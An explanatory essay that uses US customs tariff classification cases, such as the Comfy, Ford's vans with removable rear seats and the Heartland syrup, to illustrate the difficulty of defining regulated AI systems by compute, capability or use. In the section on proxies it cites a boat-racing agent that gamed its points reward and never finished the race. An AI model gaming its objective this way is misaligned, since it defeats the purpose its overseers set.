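# Customs classification disputes as evidence on how hard it is to define regulated AI systems

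## How customs law and AI law sort things into categories

Customs classification assigns each imported product to a numbered category in a country's tariff, the schedule of duties on imports. The category determines the rate of duty, and importers, customs officers and judges have argued for more than a century over where particular products belong. Laws on artificial intelligence raise a similar problem. Legislators regulate only some AI systems, so they have to describe those systems in terms that developers, regulators and courts can apply. A firm whose system falls outside the description avoids the cost of complying, much as an importer saves money when a product is placed in a category with a lower duty. Few legal definitions have been under this kind of pressure for as long as those in customs law, and much of the record is public.

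The Comfy is a fleece product that two brothers designed in 2017 by crossing an extra-large hooded sweatshirt with a throw blanket. Their company, Cozy Comfort, makes it in China and first imported it into the United States in January 2018, declaring it as a blanket. In March 2020 U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs), which collects import duties, moved it to the category for sweaters and pullovers, which has a higher duty rate. The company sued. In *Cozy Comfort Company, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Stephen Vaden of the U.S. Court of International Trade sided with Customs after a five-day trial. The evidence included an expert's water test on the fabric, photographs of customers in the snow, and the company's logo, a panda in a hooded sweatshirt.

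Eight years earlier, another judge of the U.S. Court of International Trade had reached the opposite result for a product similar to The Comfy. The Snuggie is a fleece rectangle, 71 inches by 54, with sleeves and an open back. Customs had classified it as a garment and charged a 14.9 percent duty. In *Allstar Marketing Group, LLC v. United States* (2017), the judge held that it was a blanket, which has a duty of 8.5 percent.

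Suppose a developer trains an AI model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act classifies the model by default as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra obligations, because it exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor rescinded, the developer would normally have had nothing to report about the model, because the general threshold was 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, lists both thresholds.

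### The Harmonized System

Almost every country builds its tariff on one shared list, the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, maintains. More than 200 countries and economies use it, and it covers over 98 percent of merchandise trade, according to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. The list has 21 sections and 96 chapters, and within the chapters more than 1,200 headings, each with a four-digit code. The World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* explains the code with wheat: heading 10.01, "wheat and meslin", is the first heading of Chapter 10, which covers cereals. Rabinovitch, in *Bears, Backhoes, and Bottle Toppers*, sums up the sweep of the American version as running from live horses in Chapter 1 to works of art in Chapter 97. (Chapter 77 is empty; the WCO holds it in reserve.)

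The code that Customs gave The Comfy, 6110.30.30, narrows from left to right. Chapter 61 covers knitted clothing, and heading 6110 covers sweaters, pullovers, sweatshirts, waistcoats and "similar articles". The next two digits mark a subheading, the last level shared internationally, and the United States adds the final two. Similarly, the European Commission describes its Combined Nomenclature as the HS plus the EU's own eight-digit subdivisions. Duty rates are set for these narrow categories, and neighbouring categories can have very different rates. For example, unroasted coffee beans enter the EU free of duty, while roasted beans are charged 7.5 percent (Grainger, 2024, *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies*).

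Sections and chapters also carry legal notes, which are as binding as the headings; the U.S. Court of International Trade treats them as statutory law. In the dispute over The Comfy, the relevant note was to Chapter 63, which includes blankets. The note excludes goods that belong in Chapters 56 to 62, so once the judge found that The Comfy was a pullover of Chapter 61, it could not be classified as a blanket, however much it resembled one. The WCO also publishes Explanatory Notes, which judges consult but do not have to follow. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the WCO's account of its Harmonized System Committee, on which the treaty's member states sit. The committee settles classification disputes and prepares a revision of the list every four to six years.

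Classifiers must apply the six General Rules of Interpretation in order, moving to a later rule only when the earlier ones give no answer. The rules are meant to give every product a single correct code. Grainger's abridged version runs roughly as follows.

1. Classify by the words of the headings and of any relevant section or chapter notes.
2. Treat an unfinished or unassembled article as the finished one if it already has the finished article's essential character. Read a heading that names a material as taking in mixtures that contain it.
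3. If two or more headings still fit, (a) prefer the more specific description, though headings that each describe only part of the goods tie; (b) in a tie, go by whatever gives the goods their essential character; (c) failing that, take the heading that comes last in numerical order.
4. Put goods that fit nowhere with the goods they most resemble. Classifiers rarely need this rule.
5. Classify cases and packaging with their contents, so that a camera case goes with the camera.
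6. Repeat the reasoning among the subheadings, comparing only those at the same level.

Most disputes are resolved under Rule 1. Rule 3 covers hybrid goods. In 2000, for example, Customs classified a plush Tweety bird with an alarm clock sewn inside it as a toy, because it ruled that this was the item's essential character. The final step of Rule 3 chooses the highest-numbered of the competing categories. This has no connection with the nature of the goods, but it is useful because it always produces an answer.

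Some headings name an article, while others describe goods by their use. A heading that names an article covers every form of it, including improved ones, unless the new features go "substantially in excess" of the name's ordinary meaning. Cozy Comfort relied on this exception, arguing that The Comfy reaches roughly to a typical wearer's knees while the pullover heading covers only upper-body garments. Judge Vaden called the argument "colorable" (legally plausible) but found the size incidental, since people pull The Comfy over their heads and wear it like any other pullover. He also weighed design, intended use and marketing, even though the heading names an article, because the word "pullover" already implies a way of putting the garment on. Use can therefore matter even in a category that seems to depend only on physical form.

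The importer picks a code on the customs form and pays the matching duty. Customs may accept the code or reclassify the goods. An importer who disagrees can file a protest and, if Customs denies it, sue in the Court of International Trade. The judge decides the case afresh, determining first what the headings mean (a question of law) and then whether the goods fit them (a question of fact). The law presumes that Customs was right, and the importer has to prove otherwise, but the judge must still find the correct classification. Appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. In one case in Justia's *International Trade Opinion Summaries*, Nutricia, an importer of medical foods, wanted them in the duty-free heading for medicaments. The trade court held that a chapter note excluded them, and the Federal Circuit reversed.

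Cozy Comfort got a judgment seven years and five months after its first shipment. During the dispute, it declared a new shipment as pullovers, as Customs had directed, and then protested the duty rate on that shipment.

### Three ways to define regulated AI

AI law has no shared list of this sort. Legislatures write their own definitions, and most take one of three forms. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110 applied its reporting duty to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". A capability test depends on what a model can do, which evaluators establish by testing it or by comparing it with the best models of the day. Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed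 those on record for the most advanced general-purpose models. A definition by use depends on the job that someone gives the system, whatever its size or skill. The same Act's list of high-risk AI systems includes those "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons".

One statute can combine several kinds of criteria. The EU uses a training-compute threshold by default, but the regulator may also consider other signs, including benchmark results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Bommasani and colleagues group thresholds by whether they measure the developer (by headcount, for example), the cost of the model, its performance, or its impact once people use it. In this scheme, a compute threshold measures cost, as did the $100 million threshold for training expenses in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The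 right measure depends on the law's purpose. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, point out that policies against algorithmic discrimination concern different systems and actors from other AI policies, and so need different criteria for who is covered.

### Rules, standards and proxies

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. "Speed Limit 55" is a rule, because a police officer with a radar gun can tell whether a driver has broken it. "Drive safely" is a standard, which leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. The philosopher Frederick Schauer used this pair to make a point about proxies, which are easily measured features that stand in for what lawmakers care about. Speed, for example, is a proxy for danger. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits some safe driving at 60, and under-inclusive because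 it allows some dangerous driving at 50. Lawmakers accept both errors because a number is easy to follow and enforce.

Whether a proxy is good depends on the rule's purpose. H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, imagined a rule against "vehicles" in a park. If the aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule needlessly keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the aim is to stop loud music, it misses speakers that visitors carry in by hand. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, builds on both philosophers. It defines governance misspecification as a legal rule's reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. When OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, they rewarded it for points as a stand-in for winning. The agent learned to circle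 one stretch of water, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups, and never finished the race.

Legislators have defined technologies both too narrowly and too broadly. In 1992 the U.S. Congress imposed royalties on "digital audio recording devices", expecting digital tape to dominate home recording. Its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. Record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player that copied files from a computer, and lost. The judges acknowledged that any manufacturer could now avoid the statute by passing the music through a hard drive. In 2011 Nevada's legislature meant to regulate driverless cars, but its definition also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so it had to repeal the law and write another.

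Some scholars conclude that lawmakers should rely less on proxies. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends aiming regulation at use cases and impact, and adopting technical proxies sparingly, after weighing the alternatives. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also favours fewer proxies, but says the American executive order almost certainly needed something like a compute threshold to be put into practice.

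Tariff headings are proxies in a weaker sense than AI definitions are, which limits the comparison. A government may tax pullovers more heavily than blankets to raise revenue or to protect its clothing makers. Either way, if The Comfy is misclassified, little follows beyond some lost duty and an advantage for its seller over competitors. A definition that misses a dangerous AI model fails at its main purpose. Customs disputes are therefore much better evidence of how people behave at the edge of a category than of how much harm a badly placed edge can do.

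### Disagreement, redesign and false declaration

People who complain about the abuse of categories often mean quite different kinds of conduct. In an honest disagreement, both sides describe the product truthfully but differ over which category's words fit it. Cozy Comfort, for example, hid nothing about The Comfy. Its slogan called the product a blanket that is a sweatshirt, and both sides quoted the company's marketing at trial.

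In tariff engineering, an importer openly shapes or alters a product so that it falls in a category with a lower duty. Ford tested the limits of this practice by importing vans with rear seats that it removed after customs clearance. States also design around treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a missile that travelled along an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. This did not violate the treaty's wording, and it let the Soviets approach from a direction that American early-warning systems did not cover.

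A false declaration changes the paperwork but not the product. Grainger mentions dishonest operators who declare a code with a lower duty rate, or one that avoids anti-dumping duties (extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply). In extreme cases, courts have sent people to prison for this.

Clearer wording reduces honest disagreement over customs codes, but it doesn't stop importers from declaring false ones, which takes inspection to catch. A well-chosen criterion can make it expensive to redesign a product to qualify for a different code. The same applies to AI regulation. A developer and a regulator may count training operations by different methods. A developer may also stop training just short of the limit, or train well past it and report a smaller number.

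### Four questions to put to a category

The classification of The Comfy depended on its head opening, its sleeves, the way people put it on, and the fact that it provided some warmth but no protection from extreme cold, whereas a compute threshold depends on one number. What decides membership is often less obvious than the name of the category suggests, as the role of marketing in the pullover case shows.

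Categories also differ in who can observe the feature that defines them, and when. Judge Vaden examined The Comfy himself, but no judge can examine the training of a model that finished a year ago. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while evaluation results come only after development and downstream impact only after release. Some quantities are also harder for outsiders to check. An independent evaluator may be able to reproduce a risk test, but verifying compute may require records of the machines the developer used. Timing also limits what a law can demand, since a regulator can hardly require careful handling of training data from a firm that learns it is covered only after its model is on sale.

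A company can sometimes change the feature that determines a product's legal category without changing what lawmakers care about, but doing so may make the product less attractive to buyers. Cozy Comfort could have saved on duty by opening up the back of The Comfy, which would have made it more like the Snuggie. But it would have lost a selling point, since the founders had pitched the closed back to investors on *Shark Tank* as a significant improvement on the Snuggie. The makers of mp3 players could stay outside the royalty law without giving up anything a listener would notice, because their customers' music was already on a hard drive.

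The features used to define legal categories drift away from lawmakers' concerns at different speeds. The meaning of "wearing apparel" has barely changed. In 2025 the judge still used a Supreme Court definition from 1893 and took some other definitions from a 1968 dictionary. By contrast, American officials raised the processing-speed limits on supercomputer exports six times between 1994 and 2000 as ordinary machines grew faster. Drift can come from the people being measured as well as from advances in technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* starts from the premise that metrics degrade under optimization pressure, and warns against treating each failure as an isolated fault that a better test will fix.

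### What each kind of evidence can show

Court cases are the best evidence on the first and third questions. A judgment sets out, often in great detail, which features counted, what the importer did to the product and why, and how the judge dealt with it. But litigation is slow and costly, so the reported cases are mostly disputes where a lot of duty was at stake and neither side would give way. They can't be used to estimate how often importers redesign goods, let alone how often they lie.

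Trade statistics can show the size and direction of an imbalance in declarations between categories. Grainger's interviewees, who were officials and company compliance managers, believed that honest mistakes fall about evenly between codes with higher and lower duties, though he says this should be tested. If they are right, an excess of declarations in the lower-duty of two neighbouring categories suggests something other than error. The cause could still be lawful redesign, because the figures don't distinguish products that importers have altered to fit a category from other products in it. To find false declarations, an analyst needs a second record of the same goods, such as the exporting country's figures.

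Researchers test how consistently a category is applied by giving the same product descriptions to several classifiers, who work separately, and counting how often they choose the same code. No duty depends on the answer, so disagreements come from ambiguity in the category, gaps in the description or differences in skill. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how much trouble a category will cause in practice. Classifiers may agree almost perfectly on a category that importers can avoid by sewing a pocket onto a garment, while a category that experts disagree on may cause few disputes if the duty is the same either way.

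## Court cases: importers who changed a product to change its tariff

American law on tariff engineering begins with sugar, which Congress taxed by the pound in the 1870s, at higher rates for lighter sugar. Customs officers compared each cargo with the "Dutch standard", a set of sealed bottles of sugar numbered up to 20, from dark to nearly white. The duty was 1¾ cents a pound on sugar no lighter than no. 7 and 2 cents on sugar between no. 7 and no. 10, rising in steps to 3¼ cents on the palest grades. An act of 1875 raised every rate by 25%.

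The sugar tariff used colour as a proxy for purity. Molasses makes raw sugar dark, and under the old methods draining it off improved colour and quality together. New machinery broke that link from the 1860s onward, according to Singerman's *Corruption and Control in the Nineteenth-Century Sugar Trade*. A cargo could now be dark and nearly pure, and Treasury officials suspected that producers were darkening good sugar on purpose. In 1879 they told collectors to test dark cargoes with a polariscope, which measures sugar content by passing polarised light through a solution, and to charge the purer ones at a higher grade. S. & W. Welsh, a New York importer, paid the higher duty and sued the collector for the difference. With the surcharge, the gap between the two lowest grades was about 0.31 cents a pound.

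In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the importer. Nobody disputed that the sugar looked darker than colour grade no. 7. The government had offered to prove that the producer got this colour by adding extra lime, or by pouring molasses into the pan after the crystals had formed. The trial judge refused to hear the evidence because these steps were part of manufacture, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Bradley wrote that Congress could have taxed sugar by its chemical content but had chosen colour, so the Treasury could not substitute a better criterion of its own. He saw nothing wrong with making goods to avoid a high duty, provided the importer invoiced them truthfully and let the officers examine them.

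Bradley did not decide how to treat sugar that was coloured after it was finished, though he thought this might be fraud. Justice Matthews, in dissent, saw no difference between darkening sugar in the pan and darkening it afterwards. If colour alone decided the duty, customs officers had no reason to ask what caused it, and if the cause did matter, it also mattered for sugar darkened in the pan. This is a good objection, and later courts have not fully answered it.

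Congress followed Bradley's suggestion. In 1883 it began to grade sugar by polariscope because of the artificial colouring, according to Econlib's *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust*. By 1897 the duty was 0.95 cents a pound on sugar testing up to 75 degrees (about 75 percent pure), plus 0.035 cents for each further degree, according to the text reprinted in the Southern District of New York's *Bartram Bros. v. United States* (1903). Buyers pay for sugar content, so an importer who lowered it to save duty would get a lower price. The sliding scale also left little to gain from a small change. An importer saved about nine times as much by getting a cargo under the no. 7 line in 1879 as by lowering its purity one degree in 1897.

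Congress still used colour, at no. 16, to separate raw from refined sugar, so a pure sugar that stayed dark escaped the extra duty of about one cent a pound that the 1883 act put on refined sugar. Importers also began to dispute the measurement. In *United States v. Bartram Bros*, the only question on appeal was whether "testing by the polariscope" had a trade meaning that required officers to do the test in one particular way.

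### Pearls and the "condition as imported"

Bernard Citroen brought 37 pearls into the United States in June 1906, drilled but loose. The tariff set a duty of 60 percent on "pearls set or strung", which it grouped with jewelry, and 10 percent on pearls "in their natural state, not strung or set". The customs collector charged 60 percent. Before the pearls were imported, the sellers had threaded them on a silk cord several times to show them as a necklace. The buyer, Mrs. Leeds, had worn them that way in Paris before agreeing to take delivery in America, where she added six pearls and had the necklace made up.

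In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duty on a set of imported pearls was 10 percent. It applied the rule lawyers now call "condition as imported," which requires officers to classify an article by examining the article itself in the state in which it arrives. The pearls arrived loose, so it did not matter that they had been a necklace in Paris or would be one again in a few weeks. The rule applied even if someone had prepared goods expressly to get the lower rate.

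The Court's reasons were largely practical. In earlier cases judges had tried to decide whether a set of loose pearls was matched well enough to count as a necklace in pieces, and expert witnesses had contradicted one another. In 1901 Neresheimer & Company imported two sets of graduated pearls, worth more than $123,000, in silk-lined cases with a groove that held them in order. The duty was at least $73,800 at the higher rate and $12,300 at the lower. After two rounds of rulings, the importer got the lower rate. The appeals court in Citroen's case complained that the rate had come to depend on whether the government could find evidence of how someone had used the pearls abroad.

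Congress knew about this practice. In 1909 the House passed a bill that would have taxed "collections of pearls selected, matched, or graded" as jewelry. Congress dropped the clause and instead explicitly set a 10 percent duty on loose pearls, "drilled or undrilled". The gap in the pearl tariff was therefore partly deliberate, whereas Congress closed the gap in the sugar tariff within two years.

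The same opinion limits the rule. An importer cannot escape a duty "by resort to disguise or artifice", and if the article really is the one the tariff describes, making it look like something else is fraud. The justices gave no test for telling an artifice from a legitimate preparation. The rule could also hurt importers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Henry Frankenberg Company v. United States*, a few years earlier, the importer argued that beads strung only to make them easier to transport should count as loose beads. The Court said the stringing might well be temporary, but it could not disregard the condition on which the law made the duty depend.

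### Syrup with the molasses put back

Heartland By-Products, a Michigan company founded in 1995, made the clearest attempt to exploit the rule. The United States limits sugar imports with a quota and charges a very high duty on anything above it. The quota then covered sugar syrups in which non-sugar solids made up 6 percent or less of the dissolved matter. Officers had to exclude "any foreign substances that may have been added or developed in the product" before measuring that share. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade, the duty was 0.35 cents a litre on syrups with more than 6 percent, which were exempt from the quota, and 35.74 cents a kilogram on over-quota syrups. If a litre of syrup weighs about 1.35 kilograms, the higher rate is about 48 cents a litre, well over a hundred times the lower one.

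Heartland's supplier in Ontario dissolved raw sugar in water with enough molasses to push the non-sugar solids past 6 percent. Heartland asked Customs for an advance ruling, described how the supplier would make the syrup, and received the classification it wanted in May 1995. It did not tell Customs what it would do with the syrup after importing it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2002), which gives the government's side of the case. Heartland removed the molasses in Michigan, sold the liquid sugar to makers of cereal, ice cream and candy, and shipped most of the molasses back to Ontario for the next batch.

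Imports in this category grew from under 1,000 short tons in fiscal 1995 to 118,000 in fiscal 2000, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Imports of Certain Sugar Syrups Rise Dramatically in the 1990s*. The 2000 total equaled 10.5 percent of the sugar imported under the quotas.

Customs revoked its ruling in 1999, after American sugar producers complained. Heartland won at the trade court, where the judge reasoned that molasses could not be foreign to sugar syrup because both had the same chemical ingredients. The Federal Circuit reversed that judgment in *Heartland By-Products v. U.S.* (2001). Two of the three judges relied on the words "foreign substances", which they said Customs could reasonably read to include a by-product put back into partly purified sugar. Only Judge Friedman, concurring, called the operation an artifice.

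In its brief, the Justice Department defines artifice as a "contrivance for doing indirectly what one could not do directly", quoting a 1932 case in which an importer had dissolved sugar in water and formaldehyde to get a syrup rate. That definition would fit Heartland well enough, but read literally, it would also fit the Welsh firm's dark sugar, which the Supreme Court allowed. The Department tries to distinguish the two cases by asking whether the step had any commercial purpose apart from the duty. In 1881 the Court had asked only whether the importer was honest with the officers.

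### When the product was the same and the words were unclear

Some disputes look like tariff engineering because a few design details determine a large amount of duty, even though the manufacturer did not design the product with the tariff in mind. The Nissan Pathfinder is an example. In the 1960s Europe raised its duty on American chicken, and the United States responded with a 25 percent duty on trucks, still known as the "chicken tax". The duty on passenger vehicles is 2.5 percent. Until 1989 the American tariff had a category for vehicles that carry both goods and people, and the Pathfinder was imported under it at 2.5 percent. The Harmonized System has no such category, so officers had to choose between "motor vehicles for the transport of goods" and vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". They classified the two-door Pathfinder as a goods vehicle, which raised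 its duty to 25 percent although the vehicle had not changed.

In *Marubeni America Corp. v. United States* (1994), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling for the importer that followed a three-week trial with test drives. It held that a vehicle counts as a passenger vehicle only if the purpose of carrying people outweighs the purpose of carrying goods, and that customs officers must weigh both its structure and its fittings to decide. Nissan had used the front of the frame from one of its pickup trucks to get the vehicle to market faster, but it had also moved the fuel tank to make room for a rear seat and designed a new rear suspension for a smoother ride. Customs had been classifying these vehicles by the number of doors, treating two-door models as trucks and four-door models as passenger vehicles. The court called that distinction arbitrary because many passenger cars have two doors.

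Customs officers can easily count a vehicle's doors, but after 1994 they had to decide what the vehicle was mainly designed to do. The dispute over Ford's vans showed how open to argument that question was.

### Ford's rear seats

Ford began importing the Transit Connect from a factory in Turkey in 2009. It sold a five-seat wagon and a two-seat cargo van, distinguished by a digit in the vehicle identification number. Both arrived with rear seats, and Ford declared both as passenger vehicles. After the cargo vans cleared customs, workers at the port unbolted the rear seat and its belts, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. On some vans they also replaced the side windows with solid panels. A contractor recycled the seats or threw them away. Customs found that removing the seat took less than a minute and covering the floor less than five.

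If Customs valued a van at $20,000, the duty was $500 for a passenger vehicle and $5,000 for a truck. Ford therefore saved $4,500 on that van, less the cost of a seat and a few minutes' labour.

Ford kept cutting the cost of the seat. The first vans had much the same rear seat as the wagon. During the 2010 model year, Ford removed the headrests and the mechanism that let the seat tumble forward. The next version had three seatback wires instead of seven, a cheaper cover, and an unpainted metal frame. Ford's engineers checked that it still met federal safety standards, but the company never tried it out on customers. Ford also considered taping some windows in place so that port workers could remove them more easily, but decided against it.

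Customs opened an investigation in February 2012 and reclassified the vans as trucks. Ford sued over a single shipment, which had reached Baltimore on 26 December 2011. In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), Judge Mark Barnett of the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for the company. He had declined to decide the year before because he wanted to know more about the seat, which he now found was "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one". The van arrived with seat belts in every position, child locks, carpeted footwells and side windows, and Barnett held that what Ford did to it afterwards was immaterial. He read "principally designed" as referring to the design of the vehicle, so he did not need to consider how anyone intended to use it. He treated the seats as legitimate tariff engineering.

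On 7 June 2019, the Federal Circuit reversed Barnett's ruling in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* on the same undisputed facts. The appeals judges disagreed with him about one phrase. They held that "designed" means intended or planned, so a heading for vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" requires judges to consider intended use. The van's structure still favoured classifying it as a passenger vehicle, since it had the chassis and drivetrain of the Ford Focus, a passenger car. But the rear fittings counted against Ford once the judges asked why they were there, and the evidence on use counted heavily against it. Ford built each van to order, for customers who had ordered a cargo van. Before anyone had ordered or built the vans in question, it had signed a contract to have every rear seat removed, and the judges called the seats a sham. Ford's own market research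 found that the vehicle had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle".

Ford objected that this broke the condition-as-imported rule. The judges replied that the rule allows a court to consider what a manufacturer planned before import when the words of the heading make the plan relevant. Ford also relied on a 1998 decision about bicycles, in which the same court had refused to consider a manufacturer's intent. The tariff there covered bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tires, and an importer argued that its bicycles qualified because it had shipped them with narrow ones. The court held that classification depended on whether the bicycles could take wide tires. The wording of the two tariff provisions does differ, but a manufacturer planning a product could easily miss the difference. Ford's third argument, that Customs had long accepted the vans as passenger vehicles, failed because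 Ford had raised it only in a footnote.

The government had also argued that the seats were a disguise or artifice. The Federal Circuit did not decide that point because it had already ruled against Ford on the meaning of the heading. Ford later settled the government's claims for penalties over the vans.

### Real changes, disguises, and the wording of the heading

| Goods | What decided the duty | What the importer or producer did | After import | Who won |
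|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 1881 | Colour | Allegedly darkened it during manufacture | Not at issue | Importer |
| Pearls, 1912 | Whether set or strung | Shipped them loose | Buyer made a necklace | Importer |
| Syrup, 2001 | Share of non-sugar solids, leaving out foreign substances | Added molasses | Importer removed the molasses | Government |
| Vans, 2019 | Whether principally designed for passengers | Fitted rear seats | Contractor removed the seats | Government |

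A common summary of these cases is that an importer may really change a product but may not disguise it. That fits the sugar, syrup and van cases fairly well. It fits the pearl case less well, because dealers had strung the pearls abroad, shipped them loose and delivered them to a buyer who strung them again. The Justice Department argued in its Heartland brief that the buyer, Mrs. Leeds, had a genuine reason to want loose pearls because she planned to add more. But the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on her reasons. It said that the pearls were not in the condition the tariff described.

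The wording of each heading explains the results better. "Set or strung" describes the state of the goods on arrival, so what happened to them before or after doesn't matter. The syrup provision required officers to exclude any added foreign substances, so they had to find out how the syrup was made. "Principally designed" made the manufacturer's plans relevant. On this view, Congress's wording of a heading determines how much an officer may consider beyond the goods themselves.

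This explanation also has trouble with Ford, because two courts read the same phrase and reached opposite conclusions. Importers had some reason to be surprised by the Federal Circuit's decision. The court said it was applying the Pathfinder case, where the trial judge had considered Nissan's marketing and the reasons for its design choices. But that evidence helped show the purpose of a vehicle that stayed as Nissan had built it. In Ford's case, the judges used the same kind of evidence to discount a seat that was in the van when it arrived. They said that few headings both name an article and imply a use, so the change may not reach far. For goods under such headings, a manufacturer's contracts and market research can now outweigh parts that are physically present.

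A test based on purpose is harder to satisfy with a token change than one based on loose pearls or a shade of brown, but it is slower and less predictable to apply. Ford's shipment arrived in December 2011 and the appeals court ruled about seven and a half years later, roughly as long as Cozy Comfort waited for its judgment on The Comfy. An AI law that covers systems by their intended use would need much the same evidence from developers. The polariscope test was both easy to apply and hard to evade, since an officer could measure sugar content at the dock and an importer couldn't reduce it without giving up what the buyer was paying for. Few of the features that distinguish one vehicle or AI model from another have both advantages.

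### What an importer risks by going to court

Cyber Power Systems imported cables that keep home internet terminals running during a power cut. Customs classified them as cables "of a kind used for telecommunications", which carry no ordinary duty. It also charged the extra US duties on Chinese goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which were 10 percent at first and 25 percent from May 2019. This was inconsistent because telecommunications cables in a certain price range were exempt from the extra duties. The company protested and then sued. In court the government changed its position and argued that the cables were not telecommunications cables at all, which would have made the extra duties correct and added an ordinary duty of 2.6 percent.

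In *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2026), Judge Claire Kelly of the U.S. Court of International Trade agreed with the government about the category. The cables sit among telecommunications equipment, but their purpose is to supply power, and the tariff covers cables used "for" telecommunications, which is narrower than cables used "in" it. She nevertheless held that the government could not collect the 2.6 percent duty. After Customs makes its final assessment on a shipment, it has 90 days to reopen the assessment on its own initiative. An importer has 180 days to protest, and a protest keeps the assessment open only for the importer's benefit. The government had tried to counterclaim for the money, but the court ruled in 2022 that no statute allowed it.

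This makes a lawsuit fairly low-risk for an importer. On $100,000 worth of cables from the later shipments, Cyber Power had paid $25,000 in extra duties. It would get that back if it won, and if it lost, it would have to pay its legal costs but not the further $2,600 that the judge thought the tariff required. Cyber Power lost on the extra duties, and it will presumably face the new category on future shipments.

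Redesigns that Customs accepts never come before a judge, which is another reason reported cases can't show how common the practice is. Heartland's syrup nearly avoided court this way. Customs looked into Heartland's operations in September 1997, after a tip from the industry, and closed the file the next month without taking action. A petition from Heartland's competitors three months later reopened the matter. Ford had been importing its vans for more than two years before Customs began to investigate.

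Cases that reach judgment can also represent many more shipments than they decide. Ford's suit concerned one shipment, but the company said Customs had charged the truck rate on similar vans from four model years. Citroen's lawyers, by contrast, told the Supreme Court that if he lost, he would be the only importer to have paid 60 percent on pearls of that kind.

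## Trade disputes: when technology outgrows the category

In most of the cases above, an importer arranged a product to suit the tariff and the government objected. In the Pathfinder case, by contrast, Nissan's vehicle stayed the same and officers moved it to a category with a higher duty. From the mid-1990s, authorities in the European Union reclassified computer and office equipment in the same way, and other governments challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Manufacturers were adding functions to these machines faster than anyone revised the tariff, so officials had to decide whether an improved machine was still the article that the existing wording described.

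Each WTO member has a schedule listing the highest duty it may charge on each category of goods. A member that has promised a low duty on computers cannot simply raise it. But if its customs officers decide that a product is not a computer, a different and perhaps higher ceiling applies. Reclassification can therefore undo a promise without changing any rate. When another member objects, a panel hears the complaint. In the disputes described here, either side could then appeal points of law to the Appellate Body.

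### Network equipment: computers or telecommunications gear?

Local area network (LAN) equipment, such as hubs, bridges, routers and adapter cards, links the computers in an office. The United States complained that since June 1995 customs officers in the EU had been moving this equipment from heading 8471, for "automatic data-processing machines" (computers), to heading 8517, for telecommunications apparatus, which generally had higher duties. It also complained that some officers, particularly in the United Kingdom, had taken personal computers with multimedia features out of the computer heading, raising the duty on them from 3.5 to 14 percent.

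The EU's schedule did not mention LAN equipment. The panel, which reported in February 1998, said it could not tell from the words alone whether such equipment counted as a computer. It relied instead on the "legitimate expectations" of the exporting country. During the Uruguay Round, when governments negotiated the schedules, customs officers in Ireland and the United Kingdom had generally treated LAN equipment as computers. Those countries were the main market for American exporters, who had no reason to complain. The panel concluded that the United States could expect this treatment to continue and had not been obliged to ask for clarification.

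The Appellate Body reversed that ruling in June 1998, in the WTO's *European Communities* (1998), better known as EC – Computer Equipment. It reasoned that a tariff concession is a common agreement, so one party's expectations cannot settle what it means. The EU had pointed out that an importing country would otherwise have to check the expectations of every other member before it charged a duty. The evidence of past practice was also weak, because the panel had looked at five of the twelve member states of the time, and these disagreed. Germany had consistently treated the equipment as telecommunications apparatus, while French practice varied. The Appellate Body held that inconsistent practice does not help establish what a concession means.

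The Appellate Body was "puzzled" that the panel had not consulted the HS or its Explanatory Notes, since the negotiators had made their offers in HS terms. The panel had also not considered an April 1997 decision in which the HS Committee classified certain LAN equipment as computers, though the EU had entered reservations. The Appellate Body said that clarifying the schedule had been a task for all the parties, and that exporting countries had to make sure the schedules described the concessions they had won.

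The Appellate Body did not decide which category LAN equipment belonged in, because both sides agreed that the case was only about the duty the EU had promised. The EU said that the negotiators had never discussed the question. The Americans explained that "two groups of busy negotiators", with billions of dollars of trade and hundreds of tariff lines to settle, had relied on things staying as they were. An agreement could therefore leave a product's category unclear without anyone exploiting its wording.

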